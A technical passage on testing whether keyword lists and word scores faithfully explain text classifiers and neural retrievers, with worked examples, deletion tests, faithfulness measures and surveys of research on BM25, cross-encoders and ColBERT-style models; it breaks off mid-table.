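Some complaints are about the display. One of the email students objected that the explanation showed "points" as the only word two messages had in common. The classifier had used all the words, but the explanation highlighted only the shared words with the highest weights. Changing the weight of "points" would have altered the model to fix a fault in the display. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that a system which accepts corrections needs some way to distinguish complaints about the display from complaints about the classifier.

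Designers have a reason to make the keyword list appear to accept corrections, because people stop giving feedback when a system seems to ignore it. Kulesza and colleagues hold that a system should always honour feedback, but they also require explanations to be truthful about the model, so designers can't change the display alone. Their arrows let the user partly check this. If an engineer deletes a word that had been influencing the result and no confidence figure changes, the program has probably changed only the list.

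## How can one test whether the listed words decided the class?

Deleting a word from the query text and running the system again shows whether the recommendation depended on that word. The example with the pole and the tree is small enough to do this by hand. The query text contains "pole", "tree", "cable" and "customer". A system that uses only the nearest note recommends a hoist, because neighbour A is closer than neighbour B, whose class is "dig required". Deleting one word at a time from the query, and leaving the stored notes alone, gives these similarities:

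| Word deleted | Its share of the similarity to A | New similarity to A | New similarity to B | A's lead | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | hoist |
| tree | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.83 | −0.29 | dig |
| pole | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.57 | hoist |
| cable | 0 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 | hoist |
| customer | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.41 | hoist |

(The leads come from unrounded similarities.)

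Only "tree" decides the class. "Pole" has the second-highest score on the list, but deleting it widens A's lead from 0.40 to 0.57, because it supplied about 75% of the similarity to B and only 36% of the similarity to A. "Cable" isn't on the list for A, but deleting it makes the query identical to A.

A list of the shares would therefore accurately explain why A resembles the query, but it would explain poorly why the system chose a hoist over digging.

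The deletion test changes only the query text, so it shows how the same model would treat the note without the deleted word. Setting the weight of "pole" to zero, as in the earlier example of a correction, changes the model instead. The word then disappears from the stored notes too, and the original note's similarity to A falls only to 0.93.

### A score that compares two classes

A contrastive score measures how much a word supports one class over another. Subtracting B's share from A's earlier gave contrastive scores of +0.59 for "tree", −0.07 for "pole", −0.12 for "cable" and almost zero for "customer".

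A deletion also shortens the query's vector, but the formula divides both similarities by the same query length, so the shortening can't change which of them is larger. If *c*ₜ is the contrastive score of a word and *E* is a set of words to delete, then

$$\text{new lead} = \frac{|q|}{|q_{\text{without }E}|}\left(\text{old lead} - \sum_{t \in E} c_t\right)$$

For "tree" this gives (0.40 − 0.59) × 5.23 / 3.47, or −0.29, as in the table. The class changes exactly when the contrastive scores of the deleted words add up to more than the lead. A reader who sees "tree +0.59" beside "lead 0.40" can therefore tell that deleting "tree" would change the recommendation, which they could not tell from any list of similarity shares.

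The same rule works for several neighbours if each neighbour's vote equals its similarity. With neighbour C added, digging wins by 0.14. The contrastive scores in favour of digging are +0.48 for "pole", +0.24 for "cable", almost zero for "customer" and −0.59 for "tree". Deleting either "pole" or "cable" now changes the class, but the overlap list for digging gives "pole" 0.83 and "cable" 0.24, which makes "cable" look minor.

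The rule assumes that the neighbours stay the same. In a real collection, deleting a word can bring other notes into the top five, so a developer has to rerun the whole retrieval to be sure. With 29 classes, as in the telecoms system, a deletion might also let a third class win instead of the runner-up. If votes depend on the reciprocal of a distance, as in an earlier example, they don't split into word scores of any kind. Deleting words and checking the result still works in all these cases.

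### The fewest words that change the class

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, turn the deletion test into the explanation itself. They explain a document's class with a set of words that satisfies three conditions:

1. All the words occur in the document.
2. Removing every occurrence of them changes the class.
3. Removing only some of them does not.

The last condition makes the set minimal, so it contains no unnecessary words. The set may not be unique or the shortest possible. In the example with three neighbours, "pole" and "cable" are each a complete explanation. The definition also works for redundant words such as "flat" and "roof" in the earlier example, where the explanation would be both words together.

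Trying every combination of words would take far too long for most documents. Martens and Provost therefore use a search that follows the most promising combination:

1. The program removes each word alone and records the new class and score.
2. If a removal changes the class, that word is an explanation.
3. Otherwise, the program takes the combination that has moved the score furthest towards a change of class, and tries adding each of the remaining words to it.
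4. It skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found.
5. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a limit, such as 30 rounds.

For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes, they prove that the first explanation found is as short as any. The program removes the words that contribute most to the class until the score crosses the threshold. The same argument applies to the cosine example as long as the neighbours stay fixed, because contrastive scores add up in the same way. Other models have no such guarantee. In their experiments, an extra search for shorter sets shortened the explanation by one word in fewer than 1% of cases, and could take two hours for a single explanation.

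The test used 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, which advertisers wanted to avoid. The classifiers were two support vector machines, one linear and one nonlinear, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words.

| | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Pages explained with at most 30 words | 84% | 82% |
| Average length of the shortest explanation found | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
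| Average time to find the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

Fifteen words is a lot to read, although it is a tiny part of the vocabulary. Explanations were much shorter for newsgroup messages. With a limit of ten words, explanations for the linear classifiers averaged 1.8 to 3.1 words, depending on the topic, and the method explained at least 89% of the messages. For example, a message about organ donation went into the wrong group because of the single word "atheist".

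A general list of important words is a poor substitute for explanations of individual pages. Martens and Provost ranked the words by their weight in the linear model and needed more than 2,000 of them to explain half of the web pages in their sample. The number was so high because different pages were adult for different reasons, sometimes in different languages.

### What the two lists tell a user

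Martens and Provost are sceptical about explaining a class by showing the nearest neighbours. The neighbours account for the vote, but they don't show why they were the nearest, or whether a slightly different document would have had different neighbours with the same class.

In one case from Martens and Provost, the classifier labelled a page as adult although its vocabulary suggests investment funds. Removing seven words changed the class: "welcome", "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain". They then looked up the most similar page labelled adult, which shared 44 of the page's 57 words. Those 44 include six of the seven words, but not "domain", along with others such as "and", "at", "vietnam" and "trading". A user who saw only the shared words could not have told which ones mattered.

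The shared words instead led to a page in the collection that may have had the wrong label, and correcting such a label could prevent the same mistake on other pages. The seven words do not explain why the classifier associates investments with adult content. A developer would want both lists, while a planning agent deciding whether to send a hoist would probably get more from the minimal set.

A minimal set is closer to the counterfactual explanations that the telecoms users asked for, but the search for it only removes words. It can therefore show that the recommendation would change if the engineer had not written "tree", but not that it would change if he had written "dig". Martens and Provost set aside the related question of why a document did *not* get a class, partly because the usual answer is that it contained none of countless possible combinations of words.

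The number of words in the set may also be informative. Among pages that the linear classifier labeled adult, the shortest explanation averaged 9.2 words when the classifier was wrong and 15.3 when it was right. When little evidence supports a class, removing a few words is enough to change it. A confidence figure might provide the same warning with less computation, but it wouldn't show the reader which words to check.

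### How neural classifiers get word scores

A neural classifier doesn't compute its output as a sum with one term per word, so a separate method has to score the words. Older methods remain in common use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from July 2026, lists deletion, gradients, LIME and Shapley values as the main families, along with attention weights, and notes that researchers have adapted them to models that generate text.

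LIME makes many copies of a text with different words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's probability from which words are present. Each word's score is its coefficient in this formula. If the probability of "hoist required" tends to be 0.3 higher for copies with "tree" than for copies without it, "tree" scores about 0.3. The formula approximates the classifier only near this one text. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, point out that LIME's scores need not add up to the classifier's output, unlike the shares in a cosine similarity, and that a word missing from the text can still receive a score. Shapley values fix some of these problems by averaging a word's effect over every possible set of the other words. A note of 21 words has more than a million such sets for each word, so programs have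 to estimate the average.

Gradient methods use the classifier's internal calculations instead of deleting words. The classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each number changes. A word's score is the sum of the rates for its numbers. Computing the scores takes one pass forwards and backwards through the network, while LIME may need thousands of runs. But a slight change to a word's numbers doesn't remove the word or turn it into another one. If the classifier is almost certain, slight changes may not affect the output, even for a word whose deletion would reverse the result. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up the rates over small steps from a text made up of placeholders to the real text.

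### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

All these scores need testing, and DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures that have become standard. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen class for a text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

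If the listed words decided the class, comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting them should lower the model's confidence in that class. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to keep the confidence high. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence rose when the words were deleted.

A's cosine similarity divided by the sum of A's and B's similarities can stand in for a probability, although cosine similarities are not probabilities. This ratio starts at 0.63 in favour of the hoist.

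| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 0.24 | −0.37 |
| pole | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| tree and pole | 0.52 | −0.06 |

The measures correctly separate "tree" from "pole". They also show that the effects of single words don't simply add up, since the pair scores 0.52 although "pole" alone scores below zero. Once "tree" is removed, "pole" is nearly all that connects the query to A. A developer who tests only the complete list could therefore overestimate the influence of "pole".

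The number of selected words matters as well, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They compared several methods on a classifier of film reviews, for which people had marked the passages that justified each label:

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people's markings | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
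| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

(Attention weights control how much each word contributes when the network combines information from the whole text. Agreement has a maximum of 1.)

Across the three methods, the better the words look to people, the lower the comprehensiveness. This illustrates the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, but the pattern doesn't always hold. On a fact-checking dataset, LIME came first on both agreement and comprehensiveness. Attention did badly there, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 for words in random order. Without the random row, a reader might have taken 0.037 for a small but real effect.

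### Texts that the model never learned from

If a neural classifier was trained only on complete sentences, its output for a review with half the words removed may be poor evidence of how much those words mattered. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. A model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a program then tests each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder. Because the placeholder was not in the training data, the model's output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and its designers' settings, yet that output affects every word's importance score.

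Removing the words caused this particular model's confidence to fall, so the score is true of the model in that sense. But people take a word's score to reflect what the model learned about the word from its data, and part of the score may instead reflect the random numbers from which training began.

To address this, Hase and colleagues show the model shortened texts during training. Each batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The explanation scores also changed a great deal. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency were both worse with the retrained model, and for one search method sufficiency worsened by almost 17 points out of 100. Hase and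 colleagues conclude that good scores on an ordinary model are partly an artefact, because unfamiliar texts make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence to either extreme.

The remedy explains a retrained model. That is fine for an organisation that uses the retrained model, but it doesn't show that an explanation of the old one was correct.

Hase and colleagues also compared LIME with a crude method, random search, which draws sets of words at random, tests each set and keeps the best. Both methods ran the model the same number of times, typically 1,000. Random search scored better on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Results on comprehensiveness were mixed, with LIME doing better in 7 of 10. The comparison slightly favors random search, because it selects words using the same measure on which it is then scored. It still shows that a good sufficiency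 score is easy to obtain. A set of words can make a model confident on its own even if it was not the main influence in the full text.

This problem mostly doesn't affect word-counting models. Deleting "tree" from a note sets one weight to zero, just as if the engineer had left the word out, and a nearest-neighbour system compares three words the same way it compares thirty. The test therefore shows exactly whether the word was necessary for this recommendation, but not what the system would have recommended for a realistic job without a tree, because the shortened note may be one that no engineer would write.

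### When two methods give different lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to the same neural classifier of news sentences: LIME, a method based on Shapley values and four based on gradients. For each sentence, they took the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence, and compared the lists for each pair of methods. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the words had the same rank in both lists.

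That measure is strict. If two methods choose the same 11 words but one moves the first word to the end, no position matches. Two random rankings of 44 words would agree on about 2% of positions, so a value just under 10% is low but above chance. Some gradient methods agreed much more when order was ignored, and one pair shared 61% of their top words, though two random choices of 11 words out of 44 would share 25% on average.

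Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction and 24 thought that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. In a separate online study, 86% of the answers about how to resolve such conflicts amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or "I don't know".

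Methods can give different results for the same word and all be correct, because they measure different things. In the example with one neighbour, cosine shares rank "pole" second and contrastive scores put it below zero, and both results are exact. A label such as "adds to similarity" or "changes the recommendation if removed" would show the reader what the numbers measure.

Scores for single words also leave out relations between words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* illustrates this with a claim and a piece of evidence that both mention "Rodney". Scoring each occurrence of the name separately doesn't show that the two match, so some newer methods score pairs of words. An overlap list has an advantage here because each entry is already a match between two texts.

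### Checks for an overlap list

A developer can test a keyword-overlap explanation with the stored notes and their classes. The easiest test is to calculate how much of the total score the displayed words account for. In the example with one neighbour, "tree" and "pole" supply 98% of the similarity to A, so listing only those two words omits almost nothing. If five displayed words accounted for only 40%, the screen should show that figure.

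A list of words that accounts for most of the similarity may still explain the decision poorly. The contrastive scores of "tree" and "pole" add up to 0.52, or 131% of A's lead. A figure above 100% means the unlisted words count towards the other class on balance, here because of "cable". Showing the strongest word against the recommendation would correct the impression that the evidence is one-sided.

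For the deletion test, the developer removes the displayed words from each query text, reruns the neighbour selection and the vote, and counts how often the class changes. Deleting the words one at a time as well as all together helps avoid crediting every word with the effect of a single decisive one. The 5,343 telecoms notes would be enough for this test.

The count means little unless it is compared with the count from deleting random words. In the four-word query, deleting "tree" changes the class, but deleting a word at random would do the same one time in four. Deleting the top two words, "tree" and "pole", also changes the class, but so would deleting half of the possible pairs. If deleting the two listed words changed the class in 50% of such notes, the list would be no better than chance. The random words should come from the same note and be in the model's vocabulary, because deleting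 a word the model ignores can't change the class.

The comparison is harder and fairer if the random words have tf-idf weights similar to those of the listed words. Rare words weigh heavily in every similarity score, so deleting them tends to disrupt the vote whatever class they are associated with. If deleting the listed words disrupts the vote no more than deleting equally rare words from the same note, the list mostly reflects how rare the words are.

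If the class stays the same after the listed words are deleted, the result is harder to interpret. The listed words may have been irrelevant, or the remaining words may have been enough to retrieve the same notes. The second explanation is plausible for the telecoms notes, where near-copies could explain the high test accuracy. A near-copy shares almost every word with the original, so deleting five words would leave plenty to match. The developer can tell the two cases apart by taking all notes from the same job out of the collection and repeating the test.

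## Do shared words explain a neural retriever?

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, none of which stands for a word. It can place "car repair" close to "vehicle garage" although the phrases share no words. The similarity score is still a sum of products, but its terms don't show how much each word contributed. *Complementing Lexical Retrieval with Semantic Residual Embedding* (2020) describes a trade-off in which embeddings can match meanings but lose information about individual words.

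A program can still list the words that two texts share. For "car repair" and "vehicle garage", the list would be empty, and a user would notice that something was missing. If both texts also contained "London", the list would contain only "London". That would look like a complete explanation of the match, although most of the similarity could come from "car" and "vehicle".

### A hybrid system and its list

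Al Awad and Omar (2026), in *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI*, describe a job recommender that displays such a list. They wanted a search for "software developer" to find postings for a "backend engineer", which tf-idf alone might rank too low. Their system works in three steps:

1. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model for short texts, selects the postings nearest to the query. The best results came with 250 of them.
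2. The program gives each posting a score that is 0.6 times its tf-idf similarity plus 0.4 times its embedding similarity, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1.
3. If re-ranking is on, a cross-encoder scores the top 100 again. A cross-encoder is a neural network that reads the query and the document together and outputs one number. The final score is 0.7 times that number, also rescaled, plus 0.3 times the score from step 2.

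With re-ranking on, tf-idf therefore has a weight of 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. The embedding has 0.12 and the cross-encoder 0.70. Two invented postings show how little the shared words can then contribute:

| | tf-idf | Embedding | Cross-encoder | Score before re-ranking | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Posting B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

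B wins with a score of 0.78 to A's 0.57, and the screen lists the words B shares with the query. Through tf-idf, those words contribute 0.05 to B's score, while the words A shares with the query contribute 0.14 to A's, so B would have lost on word matching alone.

The shared words may affect the result more than their weight of 0.18 suggests, however, because the embedding model and the cross-encoder also use them. "London" may raise all three numbers, but the list can't show how much it raised the other two. It also can't explain the first step, which can drop a posting that contains every word of the query because its embedding is too far away.

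Al Awad and Omar acknowledge that the explanation doesn't fully interpret the embeddings and say it offers practical transparency instead. Their screen also shows whether word matching, the embedding or re-ranking contributed most to a result, which is more than most such lists provide. A user who sees "re-ranking" has a reason to give the keywords less weight.

Their experiments measured the quality of the rankings, not of the explanations. Raising the tf-idf weight from 0.3 to 0.6 raised the share of relevant postings in the top ten from 77% to 80%. This gain is weak evidence that word matching contributes most to good rankings, because the test favoured word matching. No people judged relevance. Instead, the test used the titles of existing postings as queries and gave the top grade to postings with the same title.

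### How far word matching predicts a neural ranking

If a neural model ranked documents almost exactly as a word-counting formula such as BM25 does, a list of shared words would explain its rankings fairly well. Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2024), in *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation*, compared the two on 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing searches and web passages. For each query, they correlated BM25's scores with a neural model's scores over the 1,000 passages that BM25 ranked highest.

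They also tested a version of BM25 that counts related words, using a "relevance thesaurus" that scores word pairs from 0 to 1. If a query word is missing from a passage, the most closely related word in the passage counts as a fraction of an occurrence. For example, "vehicle" counts as 0.68 of an occurrence of "car". Because of BM25's saturation, this adds about 82% as much to the score as one occurrence of "car" would in a passage of average length.

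Kim and colleagues built the table by training another neural network in two stages. In the first, the network learned to score fragments of a query and a passage so that the scores of two fragments added up to the output of a cross-encoder. In the second, it learned to score individual word pairs inside the BM25 formula. They then ran it on a billion word pairs and kept the 553,864 that scored above 0.1.

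| Neural model | Correlation with BM25 | With BM25 plus thesaurus | Pairs of passages in the same order as BM25 | Same order, with thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.484 | 0.580 | 63.2% | 67.2% |
| Splade v2 | 0.490 | 0.583 | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| TAS-B | 0.421 | 0.513 | 61.6% | 65.3% |
| Contriever | 0.417 | 0.454 | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.411 | 0.495 | 61.5% | 64.8% |

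(The last four models turn the query and the passage into numbers separately. A coin toss would put 50% of pairs in the same order.)

A correlation of 0.48 means BM25 accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the cross-encoder's scores. Adding related words raises this to about a third. Shared words are clearly connected with what these models do, but predictions of a neural ranking based on them would often be wrong.

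The test used only passages that BM25 had ranked highly, so it leaves out documents that a neural model finds without any shared words. Including those would make BM25 look worse. But choosing passages with similar BM25 scores also tends to lower a correlation, and BM25 would look better over the whole collection because it would separate the obviously irrelevant passages from the rest. The figures are best read as describing the order among plausible candidates, which is where a user needs an explanation.

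The thesaurus, which pairs words without their context, also accounts for only about a tenth of the cross-encoder's advantage over BM25. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the relevant passage always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second, was 0.160 for BM25, 0.180 with the thesaurus and 0.375 for the cross-encoder.

Some of the best evidence that the thesaurus reflects the model comes from collections where both do badly. On a collection of debate questions, BM25 scored 0.499 for ranking quality, the thesaurus version 0.337 and the cross-encoder 0.272. The order is the same on two other collections. Kim and colleagues write that the thesaurus improved on BM25 in seven of the eight collections where the difference was significant, but their table shows it ahead in only four. This weakens the case for the thesaurus as a search method, but not as an explanation of a model that does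 badly on the same collections.

In the second stage of training, the network stopped learning from the cross-encoder's scores and learned from passages labelled relevant or not relevant instead. Some entries may therefore reflect what is relevant in general more than what this cross-encoder responds to, which makes them weaker as an explanation of it.

### Matches that no overlap list would contain

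Kim and colleagues found some unexpected word pairs through the thesaurus. For example, a search for "cud", the food that a cow chews again, can match "CUDA", a computing platform. This happens because closing quotation marks in the training data had mistakenly turned into "â". The software that splits text into pieces changes "â" to "a", so the models learned to treat a final "a" as punctuation.

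To check this, they took 500 relevant pairs of queries and passages and added one letter to the end of a word in each passage that also appeared in its query. Every letter from "b" to "z" lowered the cross-encoder's score sharply, while "a" raised it slightly. Splade and the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO behaved the same way, but TAS-B and the original Contriever did not.

Car brands gave a less convincing result. For the query word "car", the thesaurus gives Volkswagen 0.43 and Mazda 0.09. Kim and colleagues swapped the brand names in 382 passages and compared each model's average score for a brand with the thesaurus value. The correlation was only 0.28 for the cross-encoder, the model that the thesaurus is supposed to explain. With 29 brands, it has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. The correlations for Splade and the original Contriever were significant,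 at 0.41 and 0.42.

Kim and colleagues also found that the models give low scores to passages with a year near 2015 if the question contains "when". The data dates from around then, and they suspect that the current year was rarely the answer. They checked this on only one question, about when North Carolina joined an agreement called IFTA, but the cross-encoder's scores for that question followed the thesaurus closely, with a correlation of 0.75. A keyword-overlap explanation couldn't show this effect, because "when" is a stop word and the year isn't in the question.

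### Queries that imitate a neural model

The thesaurus is one table for every query, whereas Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Explain like I am BM25*, explain one query at a time. They look for an "equivalent query", a set of words for which BM25 returns nearly the same documents as the neural model returned for the original query. The candidate words come from the neural model's top ten documents. The program starts with an empty query, adds or removes words, and continues from the version whose results best match the neural model's.

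Across five neural systems, BM25 and the neural model shared about three of their top ten documents when both used the original query. When BM25 used the equivalent query instead, they shared nearly seven. For the query "what is durable medical equipment consist of", the equivalent query for a ranker called MonoT5 was "medic consist equip item patient" (in stemmed form), which drops "durable" and adds "item" and "patient". With it, BM25 returned the same top ten documents as MonoT5, in a different order.

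A user may learn something from the words that an equivalent query adds. For "who formed the commonwealth of independent states", the equivalent query contained "soviet" and "union", which suggests that the neural model had found the right commonwealth. Neither word is in the original query, so a list of shared words would have left them out.

But an equivalent query only reproduces the result, and different words might reproduce it equally well. For a question about popular food in Switzerland, the equivalent query for MonoT5 included "vacherin", a Swiss cheese. Llordes and colleagues take this as a concept that the model used. The word may just be common in the passages MonoT5 ranked highly and rare in others, which would help BM25 find those passages whatever the reason for their rank. Deleting the word from the passages and running MonoT5 again would help show whether the model used it.

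Some evidence suggests that the words don't carry over to other queries. Kim and colleagues built a thesaurus from an adapted version of this method by collecting its words across 400,000 queries. This thesaurus barely changed the quality of BM25's rankings, while their own thesaurus improved it.

### When a literal match wins

Embedding models respond to literal word matches more than their designers would like, since they are meant to capture meaning beyond the exact wording. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tests several biases of these models, separately and together, and finds that a preference for short documents, early mentions and literal matches can outweigh factual evidence in the ranking. For one of its example questions, "When was Seyhun born?", a passage that repeats the name exactly could rank above one that spells the name differently but gives the date.

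*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reviews related findings. In one study of sentence pairs, similarity scores depended more on shared nouns than on shared verbs. In another, most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only in a negation.

This makes a list of shared words more faithful to an embedding model than you would expect from its design, at least for names and other nouns, but it doesn't make the list more helpful. When a shared name has raised the ranking of a passage that lacks the answer, the list correctly includes that name, which gives the reader a convincing reason for a wrong result. Negation is a worse problem. A program that removes stop words usually removes "not", and then neither the model's score nor the list shows that one document contradicts the other.

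### BM25 inside a cross-encoder

Correlations can't show whether a neural model counts matching words or reaches similar scores in some other way. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), a preprint later published as *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff traced how one small cross-encoder computes its score. They focused on its attention heads, the components that pass information from one word's position to another's.

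They worked with pairs of documents that differ in one respect, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. Their method, path patching, goes as follows:

1. Run the model on both versions and store what every component outputs.
2. Run it again on the shorter version, but replace one head's output with the stored output from the longer version. Hold everything else fixed, apart from the component that receives the signal.
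3. Measure how far the relevance score moves. If it moves a lot, that head carries information about the extra match.
4. Treat the important heads as the new receivers and look for the earlier heads that feed them.

This led to 19 attention heads in three groups. Thirteen heads in the first nine layers do the matching, where each word attends strongly to copies of itself and weakly to words with similar meanings. The total attention from a query word to the document works like a word count that includes near-synonyms. As in BM25, it rises steeply with the first occurrence and only slightly after that. Two heads in the middle then spread information about the rarer query words across the query. Four heads near the end combine the matches into the score. One of these attends mostly to the rarest query words, and another to the most common.

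The model also has something like idf. Lu and colleagues split the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary into independent components, and the largest component had a correlation of −0.71 with idf.

They changed parts of the model to check that it uses these components. When they replaced the outputs of the 13 matching heads with averages, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. Disabling any 13 heads might do some harm, so they also ran a more specific test, editing the idf component for one word at a time. For the query "computer science department number", raising the stored rarity of "computer" should raise the score of a document that reads only "computer computer computer". Across many such cases, raising a word's rarity raised the score and lowering it reduced the score, though the pattern reversed slightly at some settings.

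Finally, Lu and colleagues tried to rebuild the cross-encoder's score as a weighted sum of the matching heads' attention, the rarity component and the product of the two. Over 12 search collections, this sum had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's scores, against 0.46 for ordinary BM25. The sum leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained. They also report that it reached about 88% of the cross-encoder's ranking quality, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each query had only ten documents to rank. By the same measure, random inputs reached 69% and BM25 slightly outperformed the cross-encoder.

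The researchers did not study the layers between the attention heads, which do much of a network's computation, and they suggest that facts the model learned in its early training may account for some of what remains unexplained. Other formulas that combine word frequency and rarity might fit as well as BM25. They examined only one model of one type, so the result may not hold for embedding models, which process the query and the document separately.

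Even so, this is the best support for keyword lists in a neural system. The cross-encoder matches words, weights them by rarity and adds up the results. But a program that lists only identical words will miss part of the sum. In another of the paper's examples, "Toronto" is added to the sentence about Quebec, and the heads that carried the effect of such related words also carried exact matches. The near-synonym count also comes from the model's own attention, so, unlike a BM25 score, it can't be computed from the two texts and a vocabulary list.

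### Scores for pairs of words

A more direct approach is to score pairs of words, one from each text. The simplest embedding models show why this makes sense. Suppose a model gives each word a fixed row of numbers and represents a text by the sum of its rows. Writing **a**ᵢ for the rows of the query's words and **b**ⱼ for those of the other text, the product of the two embeddings is

$$\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{a}_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j \mathbf{b}_j\Big) = \sum_i\sum_j \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_j$$

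so it splits exactly into one term for every pair. As an invented example with two numbers per word, let "car" be (3, 0), "repair" (0, 2), "vehicle" (2, 1) and "garage" (1, 2). After division by the lengths of the two embeddings, the cosine similarity of 0.98 breaks down as follows:

| | vehicle | garage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| repair | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

A keyword-overlap explanation includes only the cells of such a table where both words are the same. That is enough for a word-counting model, because only identical words add to the similarity. In this example, no cell pairs identical words, so all of the similarity comes from pairs of different words. The telecoms developers could have used this kind of table to explain their Doc2Vec version, but that version was not accurate enough to be worth explaining.

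In a transformer, the type of network behind most current embedding models, the numbers for "car" change with the words around it, and the split is no longer exact. Opitz and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. The first, BiLRP, works backwards through the network layer by layer, dividing each of the embedding's numbers among the words of the text. It does this for both texts, then multiplies the results to score each pair of words, one from each text. Researchers introduced BiLRP for images in 2020 and applied it to text in 2024.

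The other method, integrated Jacobians, extends the integrated gradients of the previous section to two texts. It adds up how much each word changes each number in the embedding. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, two sentences have a similarity of 0.618, and with 50 steps the pair scores add up to within 0.001 of that value. This precision requires some extra training of the model, and without it the scores are approximate.

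Explanations for a single text, such as LIME's, don't transfer well to similarity. The word "car" has no score of its own, because its contribution to a match depends on the other text. The row totals in the table are close to such a score, since they give each query word's share of the similarity to one neighbour. Subtracting the totals for a rival neighbour gives a contrastive score like the one for "tree" and "pole".

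Both methods take a lot of computation. They need a backward pass through the network for every number in both embeddings, or 768 passes for a pair of texts if each embedding has 384 numbers. The output is also hard to display, since two 21-word notes produce 441 scores.

Scores that add up to the right total can still be wrong. If a program divided 0.618 equally among all the pairs, the total would be correct but the scores would explain nothing. Opitz and colleagues cite proofs that methods of this kind have basic limits and conclude that none is guaranteed to be faithful. They recommend using several methods as independent pieces of evidence, which is reasonable for a researcher studying a model but doesn't help a planning agent who needs one list.

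### Retrievers with words in the score

Designers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model whose last step still works on words. ColBERT keeps one row of numbers for every word (strictly, for every token, which may be part of a word) instead of one for the whole text. For each word in the query it finds the closest word in the document, and it adds up these best matches:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \sum_{i \in q} \max_{j \in d} \; \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

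If "car" matches "vehicle" at 0.8 and "garage" at 0.4, and "repair" matches "vehicle" at 0.3 and "garage" at 0.6, the score is 0.8 + 0.6, or 1.4. The explanation is "car – vehicle 0.8, repair – garage 0.6", which covers the entire score without extra computation. A planner could read that about as easily as a list of shared words.

The sum is exact, but its word labels can mislead. The numbers ColBERT compares for "vehicle" also contain information from the rest of the sentence, so a high score for "car – vehicle" may partly come from "garage" or from a word that isn't in the explanation at all. Opitz and colleagues warn that such alignments can therefore deceive readers. Deleting "vehicle" from the document and rerunning the model would show how much the match depended on it.

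*COIL* (2021) describes a stricter design that matches only identical words, ignoring their endings, then scores each match according to context and adds up the scores. An overlap list contains exactly the words that contribute to this total. In the telecoms notes, a model like COIL could give a match on "flat" a low score when the word means an apartment in one note and describes a roof in the other. According to the paper, COIL did significantly better than both word-counting and embedding retrievers on two search tasks. However, exact matching alone can't connect "car" with "vehicle".

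SPLADE, from the same year, goes the other way and adds words. A neural network reads a text and gives a weight to each of the roughly 30,000 words and word pieces in its vocabulary, including words that the text doesn't contain. Nearly all the weights are zero. The program then compares the weights of two texts just as a tf-idf system does. With invented weights, "car repair" and "vehicle garage" might compare like this:

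| Word | Weight for "car repair" | Weight for "vehicle garage" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.89 |
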